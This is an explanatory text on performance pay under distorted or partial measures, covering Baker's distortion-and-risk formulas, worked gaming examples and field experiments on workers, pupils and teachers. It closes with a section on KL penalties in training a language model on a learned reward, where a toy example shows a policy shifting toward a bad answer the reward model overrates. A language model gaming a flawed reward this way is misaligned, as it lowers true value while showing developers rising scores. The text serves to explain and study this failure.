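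Faking can also do much more harm than wasting the agent's effort. Holmström describes the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers. As the bank raised its sales goals and measured performance daily, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation a far greater loss. The simple version above counts only the agent's effort on faking as waste, so where faking also harms customers or the firm, the best incentive is weaker than that formula gives.

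## How far should incentives be weakened when the measure is distorted?

An agent with a single task, no dislike of risk and no way to fake results can still respond badly to a performance measure if effort moves the measure most when it adds the least value. Economists call this mismatch distortion. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) works out how strong incentives should be under distortion. He shows that a contract that pays for something other than the principal's objective generally falls short of the ideal, even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

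### A better-informed agent

In Baker's model, the agent learns something about the circumstances before deciding how hard to work, and the principal doesn't. A salesperson, for example, may know which customers would buy without a visit. In each set of circumstances, V_e is the value that one more unit of effort creates, and P_e is how much that unit raises the performance measure P. The wage is s + bP, where b is the incentive strength.

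The derivation is simplest when effort e costs the agent ½e² and neither V_e nor P_e changes with e. One more unit of effort then earns the agent bP_e and costs e, so the agent chooses e = bP_e. The joint surplus is the value created minus the cost of effort, V_e·e − ½e². Substituting the agent's choice and averaging over all the possible circumstances (E stands for this average) gives:

expected surplus = b·E[V_e·P_e] − ½b²·E[P_e²]

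The best incentive strength is therefore:

b* = E[V_e·P_e] / E[P_e²]

This formula gives the slope of a regression line through the origin. On a chart with one point for each set of circumstances, P_e on the horizontal axis and V_e on the vertical axis, b* is the slope of the line through the origin with the smallest average squared vertical distance from the points.

Choosing the best b is the same problem as fitting a least-squares line of V_e on P_e through the origin. The ideal effort is V_e, since a unit of effort is worth making as long as it creates more value than it costs. The contract produces effort bP_e instead, which causes a loss of ½(V_e − bP_e)², so the best b minimizes the average of these squared gaps. The line has to pass through the origin because the salary doesn't affect how hard the agent works, so the agent makes no effort when effort doesn't move the measure.

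Baker gives a small example in a footnote. Suppose two sets of circumstances are equally likely. In one, a unit of effort adds 5 to value and 10 to the measure. In the other, it adds 10 to value and 5 to the measure. The average of V_e·P_e is 50 and the average of P_e² is 62.5, so b* = 0.8. A unit of effort adds 7.5 on average to both value and the measure, but the agent works hardest when effort adds least to value. At b = 0.8, the agent exerts 8 units of effort where 5 would be ideal, and 4 where 10 would be ideal.

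The last row of the table below is Baker's example. The other rows are illustrations with the same two values of effort and the same average effect on the measure.

| Effect on the measure when effort is worth 5 | Effect when effort is worth 10 | Best b | Expected surplus | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 31.25 | 100% |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 28.13 | 90% |
| 5 or 10 at random | 5 or 10 at random | 0.9 | 25.31 | 81% |
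| 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 20.00 | 64% |

In the second row, the best incentive is still at full strength even though the measure doesn't show when effort is valuable. Because the measure responds equally to all effort, the agent misses some opportunities but is never led to work harder when effort is worth less. In the last two rows, the effect of effort on the measure varies, and the agent responds to variations that are unrelated to value or run against it, so the best incentive falls below 1.

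In the last row, the two effects have a correlation of −1, so an ordinary regression line with an intercept would slope downwards, which would seem to imply charging the agent for good results. The line through the origin slopes upwards because effort adds value and raises the measure in both circumstances.

The agent's knowledge lowers the surplus here because the measure gives the agent no reason to use it well. An agent who could not tell the two circumstances apart would make the same effort in both, the best b would be 1, and the surplus would be 28.13 instead of 20. If the principal could pay for value directly, the same knowledge would raise the surplus to 31.25.

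### Patents, profits and share prices

Baker also gives the example of a company that cannot measure the value of its research and so might pay its scientists for each patent. The number of patents and the value of research may well rise and fall together over the years, since a good year for ideas raises both, but this does not show that paying for patents would work. Scientists paid this way will favor projects where another week of work is most likely to produce a patent. The company gains most if these are also the projects where another week adds the most value. If the easy patents are on small variations of existing products, the laboratory is closer to the last row of the table.

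The correlation that matters is therefore between the marginal effects, V_e and P_e. The correlation between the levels, V and P, can be very different, because many things besides the agent's effort affect both. If we add a random shock with a standard deviation of 100 to both value and the measure in Baker's example, their correlation at b = 0.8 is about 0.96. But the best incentive is still 0.8, and the contract still achieves only 64 percent of the ideal, because the shock does not change how effort affects value or the measure.

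A measure can also correlate weakly with value and still lead the agent to make the ideal effort. Adding the same amount of random noise to the perfect measure in the first row, but not to value, lowers their correlation to about 0.35 at b = 1, yet the agent makes the ideal effort in both circumstances. A principal who chose between these two measures by their past correlation with value would pick the wrong one, at least if the agent does not mind risk.

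Gibbons gives a business example, drawing on a later article by Baker. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price both rise and fall with the business cycle, so the two may be highly correlated. But earnings respond only to managers' short-term actions, while the share price also reflects their long-term ones. Managers whose pay depends on earnings therefore have a reason to neglect the long term, no matter how closely earnings have tracked the share price.

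### Distortion as an angle

In Baker's 1992 model, the agent varies one kind of effort across circumstances. In other versions of the theory, the agent has several kinds of action, and the question is whether the measure weights them as the principal would. Accounting researchers call this property congruity. A measure is perfectly congruent if each action's effect on it is proportional to that action's effect on value. According to Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006), this line of work began with Feltham and Xie's *Performance measure congruity and diversity in multi-task principal/agent relations* (1994).

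An extreme failure of congruity occurs when an action raises the measure but creates no value. In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, Thiele (2007) notes that Feltham and Xie call this window dressing. Thiele also recounts that AT&T rewarded its software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and soon discovered that its programs were longer than they needed to be.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses two parameters, distortion and risk, to describe a performance measure. With two actions, a₁ and a₂, value is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, plus noise. Distortion is the angle θ between the vectors f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂), drawn as arrows from the origin. When θ is zero, the measure weights the actions in the same proportions as the principal would. When θ is 90 degrees, raising the measure has no net effect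 on value.

If the actions cost the agent ½a₁² + ½a₂², written ½|a|² for short, an agent who does not mind risk chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The best incentive strength is then:

b* = f·g / |g|² = (|f| / |g|)·cos θ

Here f·g stands for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. This has the same form as the 1992 formula, but it sums over actions instead of averaging over circumstances. In Baker's footnote example, the arrows (5, 10) and (10, 5) are about 37 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.8.

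### A worked example

As an illustration, let f = (5, 0) and g = (4, 3). The first action is useful work, and the second is pure gaming, which raises the measure but has no value. The angle between f and g is again about 37 degrees.

If the principal could pay for value directly, the agent would do 5 units of useful work and no gaming. This would create value of 25 at a cost of 12.5, leaving a surplus of 12.5. A contract on the measure instead leads the agent to do 4b units of useful work and 3b units of gaming, which creates value of 20b at a cost of 12.5b².

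| b | Useful work | Gaming | Measure | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 25 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 40 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 50 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

The surplus peaks at 8, when b is 0.8, and falls back to zero at 1.6. The measure and the value before subtracting the cost of effort both rise throughout, so a principal who looked only at those two columns would see no reason to stop raising b. Past 0.8, however, the cost of effort rises faster than the value. The principal bears that cost, because the salary has to be high enough for the agent to accept the job.

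At b = 0.8, the surplus is 4.5 below the ideal. Of this, 2.88 is the agent's cost of doing 2.4 units of gaming. The other 1.62 is lost because the agent does 3.2 units of useful work instead of 5. The principal could get the full 5 units by raising b to 1.25, but the agent would then game so much that the surplus would fall to about 5.5.

As with the faking described earlier, the agent wastes very little effort when the incentive is small enough, so some incentive is worth paying in this example. Any useful work the agent would do without a reward adds to the surplus but does not change b*, because these two actions, unlike the tasks in Holmström and Milgrom's model, do not compete for effort.

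The best incentive can still fall to zero if gaming does direct harm. Suppose each unit of gaming reduces the principal's payoff by 3, perhaps by harming customers, so that f = (5, −3). Then b* falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the surplus falls from 8 to 2.42. Once the harm reaches about 6.7 per unit, it offsets the value of the useful work that the incentive produces, and the principal should not pay for the measure at all.

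### How much a weaker incentive saves

In the worked example, the best contract achieves 8 out of 12.5, or 64 percent of the ideal. This is the square of 0.8, the cosine of the angle. Putting b* into the surplus gives the general result:

best surplus = (f·g)² / (2|g|²) = ½|f|²·cos²θ

Since the ideal surplus is ½|f|², the best contract achieves the fraction cos²θ of it. Budde proposes this squared cosine as the index of congruity because it translates directly into surplus. The best contract achieves 75 percent of the ideal surplus when the measure is 30 degrees from value, half at 45 degrees, and a quarter at 60 degrees.

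Some loss always remains because the ideal actions are at the point (5, 0), while a contract on the measure can only produce points on the line through the origin and (4, 3). Changing b changes how far along the line the agent goes, but not the line's direction. The principal does best at the point on the line nearest the ideal, which is (3.2, 2.4). This point is a distance of 3 from the ideal, and the lost surplus is half the square of that distance, or 4.5.

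Weakening the incentive helps the principal only a little when the angle θ between f and g is small, but it is essential when the angle is large and the measure is badly distorted. Suppose, as here, that f and g are equally long, so that b = 1 would be right for an undistorted measure. Setting b = 1 then achieves 2cos θ − 1 of the ideal surplus, while the best rate achieves cos²θ. In the worked example, these shares are 60 and 64 percent, so the weaker incentive recovers only a tenth of the surplus lost to distortion at b = 1. At 60 degrees, b = 1 achieves none of the ideal surplus, while the best rate achieves a quarter of it.

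A principal who has to guess b* will get at least 75 percent of the best surplus with any b between half and one and a half times b*. Setting b too high loses as much surplus as setting it too low by the same amount, up to twice b*, where the surplus is zero. Beyond that, the incentive is worse than no incentive, and the harm grows without limit as b increases.

Uncertainty about how easy the measure is to game is a reason to weaken the incentive. Suppose the agent knows how strongly gaming moves the measure, but the principal knows only that the effect is 0 or 6, with equal probability, so the average is still 3. Baker's 1992 formula, with the sum over actions inside each average, then gives b* = 20/34, or about 0.59, instead of 0.8. The waste from gaming grows with the square of the effect, so the possibility of a 6 raises the expected waste by more than the possibility of a 0 lowers it.

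A second measure could raise the surplus more than any adjustment to b. If the principal could also observe gaming, it could pay 1.25 per unit of the first measure and deduct 3.75 per unit of gaming. The agent would then do 5 units of useful work and no gaming, and the surplus would reach 12.5. The incentive on the original measure would rise from 0.8 to 1.25, because it would no longer have to make up for the missing measure of gaming. Thiele reports that a principal can get undistorted effort with enough suitable measures, and Feltham and Xie also studied how to combine several measures.

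### Adding risk

Baker's other parameter is risk. If the agent dislikes risk by an amount r and the measure has noise with variance σ², the agent loses ½rb²σ² from uncertain pay, as in the earlier multitask model. The best incentive becomes:

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use this formula and adopt Baker's angle as their measure of distortion. The risk term is rσ² when effort costs ½|a|². In Budde's more general model, effort costs |a|² when the actions are independent, so the risk term is 2rσ². The terms differ only because the two versions scale the cost of effort differently, so combining a formula from one paper with a cost function from the other makes the risk term wrong by a factor of two.

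The best surplus is now a product, as Budde shows:

best surplus = ½|f|² × cos²θ × 1 / (1 + rσ²/|g|²)

If rσ² is 25 in the worked example, b* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the surplus falls from 8 to 4. The new surplus is 12.5 × 0.64 × 0.5, where 12.5 is the ideal surplus, 0.64 is the fraction left after distortion, and 0.5 is the fraction of the remainder left after risk.

The best incentive can be weak because the measure is distorted or because it is noisy, so we can't tell which from its strength alone. A perfectly aligned measure with g = (5, 0) and rσ² = 75 has a best incentive of only 0.25. Its best surplus is about 3.1, compared with 8 for the distorted but noise-free measure. In this example, the principal should prefer the distorted measure once rσ² for the aligned one exceeds about 14.

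Baker argues that many difficulties in designing real contracts are trade-offs between risk and distortion, and applies the idea to research laboratories and nonprofit organizations, among others. This trade-off helps explain why, as Kaarbøe and Olsen report, a measure with little noise may still get little weight in a contract. Such a measure carries little risk but may be highly distorted.

### What counts as weak

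The numerical value of the incentive strength depends on the units of the measure, so a strength of 0.8 is not necessarily weak just because it is below 1. Suppose the principal in the worked example counts every point of the measure as two. Then g doubles to (8, 6) and b* halves to 0.4, but the agent still does 3.2 units of useful work and 2.4 of gaming, earns the same pay, and produces the same surplus.

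Gibbons separates b* into scaling and alignment. Scaling is the ratio |f|/|g|, which converts points of the measure into units of value. Alignment is the cosine, and only it reflects how distorted the measure is. A measure with g = (50, 0) has a best incentive of 0.1, but it is perfectly aligned and produces the full surplus of 12.5. With g = (0.4, 0.3), the best incentive is 8, yet the measure is as distorted as the original one and loses as much surplus.

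We therefore need a rate to compare an incentive with before we can call it weak. A commission of 2 percent may be a stronger incentive than one of 10 percent if the two apply to different things. A natural choice for the comparison is |f|/|g|, the best rate for an undistorted measure of the same sensitivity. The best b divided by this rate is cos θ, whatever the units.

With a risk-averse agent, we also have to distinguish a change of units from an increase in the measure's sensitivity. Counting each point as two doubles both the effect of effort on the measure and the noise, so in the example with rσ² = 25, b* falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the surplus stays at 4. If effort moves the measure twice as much while the noise stays the same, b* falls only to 0.32, and the surplus rises to 6.4. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that greater sensitivity does not always lower the best incentive. If the measure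 is very insensitive to begin with, b* first rises with sensitivity, because the measure becomes worth using despite the risk, and falls only once |g| exceeds √r·σ.

### Limits of the formula

The angle between f and g describes the loss correctly only if the actions are independent and equally costly. Budde considers a case where only the first action has value but the measure counts both equally. The angle is 45 degrees, so with independent actions the best contract for a risk-neutral agent achieves half the ideal surplus. If each action makes the other easier, with a cost of a₁² + a₂² − a₁a₂, the best contract achieves three quarters. Even an agent who received the full value would do some of the second action, because it makes the first easier, so the measure distorts the agent's effort less than the angle suggests.

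Competition between the actions has the opposite effect. If the cost is a₁² + a₂² + a₁a₂ and effort can't be negative, the same measure achieves only a third of the ideal. Budde concludes that the measure's resemblance to the objective matters only as far as it helps match the agent's effort to the ideal effort.

A principal may also set the bonus rate below b* for a reason unrelated to distortion. The formulas so far maximize the joint surplus, assuming the salary can divide it in any way, even by making the agent pay for the job. Thiele studies an agent who can never owe the principal money. The principal then cannot recover the agent's gain from the bonus by lowering the salary, and the most profitable bonus rate is half as large. In the worked example, b would be 0.4. The principal would keep 4 and the agent 2, so the joint surplus would be 6 instead of 8. The rate would be halved even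 for a perfectly congruent measure, so a small bonus does not show that a measure is distorted.

A low b in the contract does not always make the agent's real incentive low. For example, Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers may still have a reason to teach to the test when a school sets b at zero by leaving test scores out of their pay. Good scores can make a teacher look talented, which may lead to later raises or a choice of classes.

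In their model, such career incentives can reverse the usual advice to weaken incentives when the measure is distorted. Suppose an agent can impress future employers with work that the present principal doesn't value. A strong bonus on the contract's measure may then be useful, even if that measure is distorted, because it draws the agent away from that work.

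## Do weaker incentives work better when people are paid on a partial measure?

To test the multitask model on people, researchers have to find out how a pay scheme affected the work it didn't reward. Employers don't pay for that work because it is hard to observe, which also makes it hard to study. The early evidence therefore came from the contracts that firms choose, which are much easier to observe.

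### Sales forces and franchises

In 1984, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that makers of electronic components tended to sell through their own employees, rather than independent representatives, when some aspects of a seller's performance were hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom cite this as support for their view that employment, with its weak incentives, suits such work. They also point to chains that run some stores themselves and franchise the rest. Franchisees have strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned stores, by their account, receive no incentive pay.

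The model predicts both patterns, but firms could have arrived at them for other reasons. For example, Holmström and Milgrom suggest that a seller whose work is hard to measure might spend the day earning commission on competing products, and that a firm may find it easier to forbid this for employees than for outsiders. The sales-force pattern would then come mostly from the power to forbid other work rather than from weak pay. A firm's choice of contract also does not show whether the unrewarded parts of the job would have suffered under stronger pay.

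Some of this evidence also counts against the theory. In the 1991 model, a riskier business makes ownership by the agent less attractive, so chains should keep their riskier outlets and franchise the safer ones. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, lists five studies of whether firms franchise or integrate. Three found more franchising where risk was higher, and two, including Anderson and Schmittlein's, found no relationship. All three studies of sharecropping found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were more variable. Of eleven studies of executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones, and five found no significant link.

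Prendergast attributes the positive relationship to delegation. A construction company that knows Canada well can tell its Canadian project manager what to do, check that the work happens, and pay a salary. In Armenia, it doesn't know what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit.

In his simplest model, two activities look equally good to the principal, and their payoffs vary independently with standard deviation σ. An agent who can see both payoffs, and whose pay depends on results, picks the better one. On average, that choice yields σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than an activity the principal assigns blindly. The gain from paying for results therefore grows with uncertainty, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. The eight studies he lists on monitoring and franchising all fit this account. They found more franchising where direct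 supervision was harder, such as at outlets far from headquarters.

This gives an explanation for the franchise pattern that doesn't involve neglected tasks. But the explanation depends on a good measure of output, according to Prendergast. A surgeon paid according to death rates might avoid dangerous cases, probably more easily in experimental surgery than in routine appendectomies, where colleagues would notice. If uncertainty also makes the measure easier to distort, he argues, incentives can need to be weaker in uncertain settings, not stronger. In his formula, this can happen only over a limited range, because the loss from distorted effort can never exceed what the effort was worth, while the gain from a better choice of activity keeps growing with σ.

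The studies he collected count against the parts of the theory that rely on risk. They provide much less evidence about displaced effort, which can justify a fixed wage even for an agent who is indifferent to risk. To test that part of the theory, researchers had to measure the unrewarded work themselves.

### Clock factories in Fujian

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, hired inspectors to secretly check factory workers' output. They ran nine sessions at five firms in south-eastern China between 2009 and 2012, with 126 workers who packaged products or assembled clock parts. The factories counted what each worker produced. They sampled at most 5 percent of units for quality and did not record who had made them, so workers had little reason to fear that anyone would trace a mistake to them.

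After a baseline period, each worker worked one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. In the bonus round, workers earned extra for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 percent above baseline output. The bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay. In the control round, workers got only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

The letter alone raised hourly output by 9.4 percent over the baseline, and the bonus raised it by 25.6 percent, about 16 percentage points more. Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus also increased the defect rate by 72 percent compared with the control round, but defects were rare to begin with. On average, workers made 0.9 percent of possible mistakes in the baseline period, 1.2 percent in the control round and 1.6 percent in the bonus round. The increase from the control round to the bonus round is only about a third, and it narrowly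 misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The larger estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, which compares each worker only with themselves. About a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added a tiny constant to every observation. They report that the size of the constant doesn't affect their results, but the direction of the effect is still more convincing than the 72 percent figure.

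Quality fell, but total value probably did not. Hong and colleagues note that output net of defects rose in all their estimates. Whether a firm gains depends on how much a defect costs it. If we roughly assume that each unit can have only one defect, the bonus brought 16 percent more units and extra defects equal to about 0.7 percent of the control round's output. A defect would have to cost the firm about 25 times the value of a good unit to cancel the gain, before counting the cost of the bonus. That seems unlikely for a badly packed wall clock, though it might be true of a faulty brake.

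The results also depended on how workers were normally paid. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus increased output by 29 percent over the control round, and Hong and colleagues associate it with a 97 percent rise in the defect rate. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7 percent and the defect rate did not change significantly. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers.

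Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers may already have been producing about as much as they could. Piece rates could still have harmed quality, because in the model the ordinary piece rate would have drawn effort away from it before the experiment began. Comparing the two groups' defect rates wouldn't show whether this happened, since the groups did different tasks.

These workers had weaker incentives in the control round, and they produced fewer good units. But the researchers did not try to find the most profitable scheme. Their bonus also lasted only six to eight working hours, and a permanent one might change how carefully people work in ways that can't be seen in a single day.

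### Paying for mathematics in Houston

In *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012) found a much larger loss on the unrewarded tasks. They ran a randomized trial in 50 low-performing Houston schools during the 2010–11 school year. In half of them, fifth-grade pupils earned $2 for each math objective they mastered in a practice program. Their parents earned another $2, plus $20 for each meeting with a teacher about the child's progress in math. Teachers earned $6 per meeting and could receive up to $10,100 in bonuses for test results. Payments totaled about $875,000.

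Pupils in these schools mastered 1.09 standard deviations more objectives than pupils in the other schools. The next table gives the effects on the state tests, also in standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.

| Pupils | Maths | Reading | Maths a year after payments ended | Reading a year after payments ended |
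|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.08 | −0.08 | not separately given here | not separately given here |
| Higher-achieving | +0.23 | no change | still positive | no change |
| Lower-achieving | no change | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.17 |

On average, the loss in reading cancelled the gain in maths, and scores in science and social studies fell as well. Unless a point in maths is worth more than a point in another subject, the payments reduced the pupils' total learning. Fryer and colleagues conclude that pupils, parents and teachers treated the subjects as substitutes, and the multitask model recommends weak incentives in that case.

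The measure was also a poor guide to how well the lower-achieving pupils knew mathematics. They mastered 0.69 standard deviations more objectives than similar pupils elsewhere but did no better on the maths test. Fryer and colleagues think that these pupils worked harder than before, got disappointing results, and concluded that they were less able than they had thought. Surveys found little change in how much pupils enjoyed the work for its own sake, which counts against the common explanation that payment destroys interest. The 1991 model doesn't cover this kind of harm, because it assumes that an agent knows what effort will achieve and that nothing carries over to the next year.

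Fryer and Holden (2013) report in *Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives*, another account of the same trial, that the higher-achieving pupils were still ahead in maths and no worse in reading two years after the payments ended.

In Washington, the researchers paid pupils for several things, including attendance, behaviour, homework and wearing a uniform. Scores rose in maths and reading. This fits the idea that paying on more measures draws less effort away from any one subject. But the trials took place in different cities, and only Houston paid parents and teachers, so the number of measures may not explain the difference in results.

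### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

The Houston result does not hold everywhere that schools reward test scores. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a Dutch charity's prize scheme for teachers in western Kenya. The charity randomly assigned 50 schools to the scheme and 50 similar schools to a comparison group. In 1998 and 1999, it gave teachers prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary, if their school's pupils did well or improved most on district exams. It counted a missed exam as a very low score so that teachers would not encourage weak pupils to drop out.

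By the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exam. The dropout rate did not change. Scores on the district exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, but on a separate exam that earned no prizes the effect was close to zero. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects on the two exams differed.

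The teachers' behaviour supports the same conclusion. With the prizes, they were still absent about 20 percent of the time, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. Three-quarters of them said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils reported no difference. The gain on the formula disappeared once the prizes stopped.

Here the unrewarded work neither suffered nor improved, plausibly because the new effort did not compete with the old. Preparation sessions take place in the evenings, at weekends and in school vacations, so they need not take time from lessons. The teachers' default effort was also low, so it had less room to fall. These explanations are inferences from the theory, and Glewwe and colleagues did not test them separately.

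As for total value, the scheme may have taught pupils little that lasted. A better exam result can win a child a place at secondary school, but largely at another child's expense. The measured results look far better. J-PAL, a research network that compares the cost of anti-poverty programmes, calculates that in its second year the scheme improved test scores by 6.29 standard deviations per $100 spent. An education ministry that saw only the cost per point would consider the prizes a bargain, but J-PAL also reports no long-run effect on scores.

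Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, tested fixed pay more directly. They randomly assigned teacher labour markets in Rwanda to advertise either a fixed wage or performance pay. After teachers had started work, they randomized again by school, so that some who had applied for a fixed wage received performance pay, and vice versa. This separated the effect of pay on how hard teachers work from its effect on who applies. By the second year, the effort effect of performance pay was 0.16 standard deviations. Fixed pay did worse on that outcome, but the result doesn't show what happened to any work the outcome leaves out.

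### Protecting the unrewarded task

In several other workplaces, strong incentives raised output without any sign that quality fell. The best-known example is from Edward Lazear's 2000 study of car windshield installers, whose output rose when their employer introduced piece rates. But as Hong and colleagues point out, installers who did a job badly had to redo it at their own expense. This rule made quality part of the incentive, so the installers were not paid on a partial measure. The case supports strong incentives for quantity when someone can trace bad work to the person who did it.

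Hossain and List had earlier run a similar experiment in one of the Fujian factories, on tasks where managers could see quality. A bonus for quantity did not lower quality. Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid referees at an economics journal to send in their reports on time. The referees became much faster. Their advice to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter. Hong and colleagues conclude that employers who can't pay for every part of a job should at least try to observe the unpaid parts, and perhaps publish what they find.

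Observation can't be the whole explanation, because workers sometimes improve quality for no apparent reward. In one experiment cited by Hong and colleagues, workers responded to a generous piece rate by working more carefully, even though care earned them nothing. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on trade-offs as mixed and mostly weak. The observational studies they list as giving the theory some support include one by Dumont and co-authors on Quebec physicians who moved off fee-for-service pay. That change is particularly relevant because it weakened an existing incentive, whereas most of the experiments added a new one.

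An agent's own preferences may also protect the unrewarded task. In *Misaligned agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) model a firm that can measure cost well but quality badly. If the firm strongly rewards low costs, a manager who shares its priorities will cut quality too far. The usual remedy is to weaken the incentive. In their alternative, the firm appoints a manager who cares more about quality than it does, and strongly rewards that manager for cutting costs. The manager's concern for quality keeps them from cutting it too far, and the bonus gives them a reason to use their private knowledge of where savings are possible.

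This result holds only if the manager knows something that the firm doesn't and the performance measures are informative but imperfect. With perfect or useless measures, the firm does best with a manager who shares its priorities. The result is also theoretical, although Chaigneau and Sahuguet point to a 2024 study which found that many social enterprises combine a social mission with bonuses for commercial tasks. In practice, it is hard for an employer to find out whether an applicant cares about quality before offering a large bonus that could encourage neglecting it.

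### The best strength

These experiments mostly compare one performance-pay scheme with no performance pay, or with whatever people earned before. Finding the best incentive strength would require testing several rates for the same job, measuring the unrewarded tasks, and reaching some agreement on what each task is worth. The evidence shows that effort shifts toward what is paid for in some settings, but not that a weaker version of the same incentive would generally have worked better. In the Fujian factories, the stronger incentive probably produced more value.

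In the model, the best strength for an incentive depends on how much the tasks compete for effort, and the Houston trial suggests that the best strength can vary considerably between pupils in the same scheme. Judged on maths and reading alone, paying higher-achieving pupils was better than not paying them, but the reverse was true for lower-achieving pupils. A school district that had to offer everyone the same $2 would have to favour one group over the other.

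## What does a KL penalty do to a model trained on a learned reward?

A KL penalty subtracts more from the training objective the further the model moves from the reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the model. Moving further away therefore improves the objective only if it raises the reward model's score by more than it raises the penalty.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref answering the same prompt, it is:

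D_KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The sum runs over every possible answer y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A developer estimates the divergence by sampling answers from the policy, dividing the policy's probability of each answer by the reference's, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

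Because KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, the penalty falls mainly on making rare answers common. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a thousand times. A policy that never gives this answer, but keeps the others in the same proportions, has a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats. A policy that gives only this answer has a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

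### The objective and its solution

The developer looks for the policy that maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times the divergence. For a single prompt, this is:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·D_KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution in a few steps. First, define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β):

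π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. When we put this into the objective, π_ref cancels:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·D_KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

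*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) specifies that this requires β to be positive and the reference policy to give every answer some probability. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its score, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite.

When β is very large, exp(r(y)/β) is close to 1 for every answer, so π* is almost the same as the reference policy. As β approaches zero, even a small lead in score outweighs any difference in the reference probabilities, so all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer.

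Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead approximate π* by sampling answers, subtracting β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each one's score, and training the model on the result. Rafailov and colleagues avoid Z by rearranging the formula for π* to solve for the reward. Z cancels when they subtract one answer's reward from another's, which leaves β times the difference between the answers' log ratios. They can then train a policy directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, using a formula that still includes the KL penalty.

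### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt. A is passable, B is good, and C is bad, but the reward model scores C as excellent. The numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.299 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | 5 | −5 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.700 by e, 0.299 by e² and 0.001 by e⁵, which gives 1.90, 2.21 and 0.15. Dividing by their total, 4.26, gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.03. The next table gives the best policy for several values of β.

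| β | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.700, 0.299, 0.001 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.583, 0.411, 0.006 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.447, 0.519, 0.035 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.119, 0.375, 0.506 | 3.03 | 3.40 | −1.66 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 6.91 | 5.00 | −5.00 |

With a strong KL penalty (a high β), training mostly moves probability from A to B, which is a real improvement, but as the penalty weakens, C becomes common. The expected true value peaks at about 1.38, when β is about 1.5, and falls below the untrained model's once β is below about 0.97. The expected proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watches only that reward won't see the true value decline.

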